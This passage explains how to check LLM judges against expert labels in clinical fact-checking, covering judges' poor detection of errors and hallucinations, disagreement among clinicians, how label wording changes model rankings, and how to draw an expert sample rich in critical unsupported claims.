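A judge can agree with experts on most items yet rarely catch errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong tested 14 models as judges of feedback on faulty Python programs. The judges recognised over 96% of correct feedback but under 25% of incorrect feedback. If 95% of the items were correct, a judge with those rates would still agree with the experts on about 92% of them. Similarly, in one healthcare study in the review, a Claude model's kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on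 altered ones.

Results for hallucinations in radiology were poor. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients. Groups of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each summary, and six medium-sized models rated the same summaries. Consistency, measured with Kendall's coefficient of concordance (0 to 1), reached 0.76 for relevance but only 0.37 to 0.55 for hallucinations.

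The hallucination results may be even worse than they look, because 0.5 normally means no association when this coefficient compares only two sets of ratings, here the radiologists' consensus and one model's. One judge accepted an invented mention of alcohol abuse in a summary. Another reported that an X-ray was missing from the record when it was there. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to look for hallucinations in such texts. They tested only models that could run on two consumer graphics cards, so larger models may do better.

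### What counts as the expert label when experts disagree

In one study in the healthcare review, an LLM judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is an easy test because when experts split on a yes-or-no label, either answer passes.

Clinicians disagree most about claims that may be unsupported. VeriFact, a system that checks hospital notes against the patient's record, comes with more than 13,000 statements, each reviewed by at least three clinicians. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' on 93.2% of statements, while agreement among the clinicians was 88.5% at best. However, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when at least one clinician chose "not supported" or "not addressed",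 the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose two clinicians check 100 claims. Both call 88 supported and four unsupported, and they split on the other eight. They agree on 92% of all claims, but on only four of the 12 that at least one of them called unsupported. The error rate is 4% if the rule requires both to call a claim unsupported, and 12% if one is enough. Correcting the automatic rate with expert labels cannot settle which rule to use, because it only brings that rate into line with the rule the evaluator chose.

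Some disagreements are about standards, so more careful reading will not resolve them. The radiologists who worked with cancer patients needed summaries to list past treatments, while those who read screening scans considered such details redundant.

The wording of the label can matter just as much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to support each clinical claim with an exact quotation from a guideline. The quotations from claude-opus-5 supported at least part of 97.7% of its claims, but every detail of only 37.1%. For gpt-5.4-mini the figures were 96.1% and 60.3%, so requiring full support reverses the ranking. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from claude-opus-5 rose to 85.1%. Most of its shortfall therefore came from poorly chosen quotations for claims that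 the guidelines did support.

For critical claims, it seems best to keep each expert's label and report the error rate under both rules. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a passage one expert missed, but if the experts still disagree afterwards, a single consensus label would hide the disagreement. The cardiology study had only one clinical expert, so nobody knows how many of its 284 true hallucinations a second expert would have confirmed.

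### Drawing a sample with enough critical claims

A simple random sample wastes most of the experts' time because few claims are both critical and unsupported. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them are critical, and 20 of the critical claims are unsupported. A random sample of 500 claims would contain about 50 critical claims and, on average, one unsupported critical claim. Similarly, only seven of the 100 items in Kan's pharmacist audit were labeled "conflict".

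Dividing the critical claims by the checker's verdict is more efficient. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, the checker would flag 67 of the 1,000 critical claims, including 18 of the 20 unsupported ones. Experts could label all 67, plus a random 300 of the 933 unflagged claims. If they found no errors among the 300, the rule of three would put the error rate in the unflagged group at no more than 1%, or about nine missed errors. With 367 expert labels, the UCCR would then be estimated at between 1.8% and 2.7%. Any error found among the 300 would count as about three, because each sampled claim represents about three unflagged ones.

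A second checker can further narrow the search for wrongly accepted claims. In the cardiology study, three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, against two of the 89 it agreed with. An evaluator could label every disputed claim and a random share of the rest, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its true size.

The experts should see flagged and unflagged claims mixed together, without the checker's verdict. At least two should label each flagged claim, since disagreement is most likely there. The sample should also cover many questions, because repeated claims add little information. The 606 cardiology flags, for example, covered 160 distinct claims. If a model or a phrase list selects the critical claims, experts also need to check some of the claims it left out. Otherwise, dangerous statements it missed would never enter the sample.
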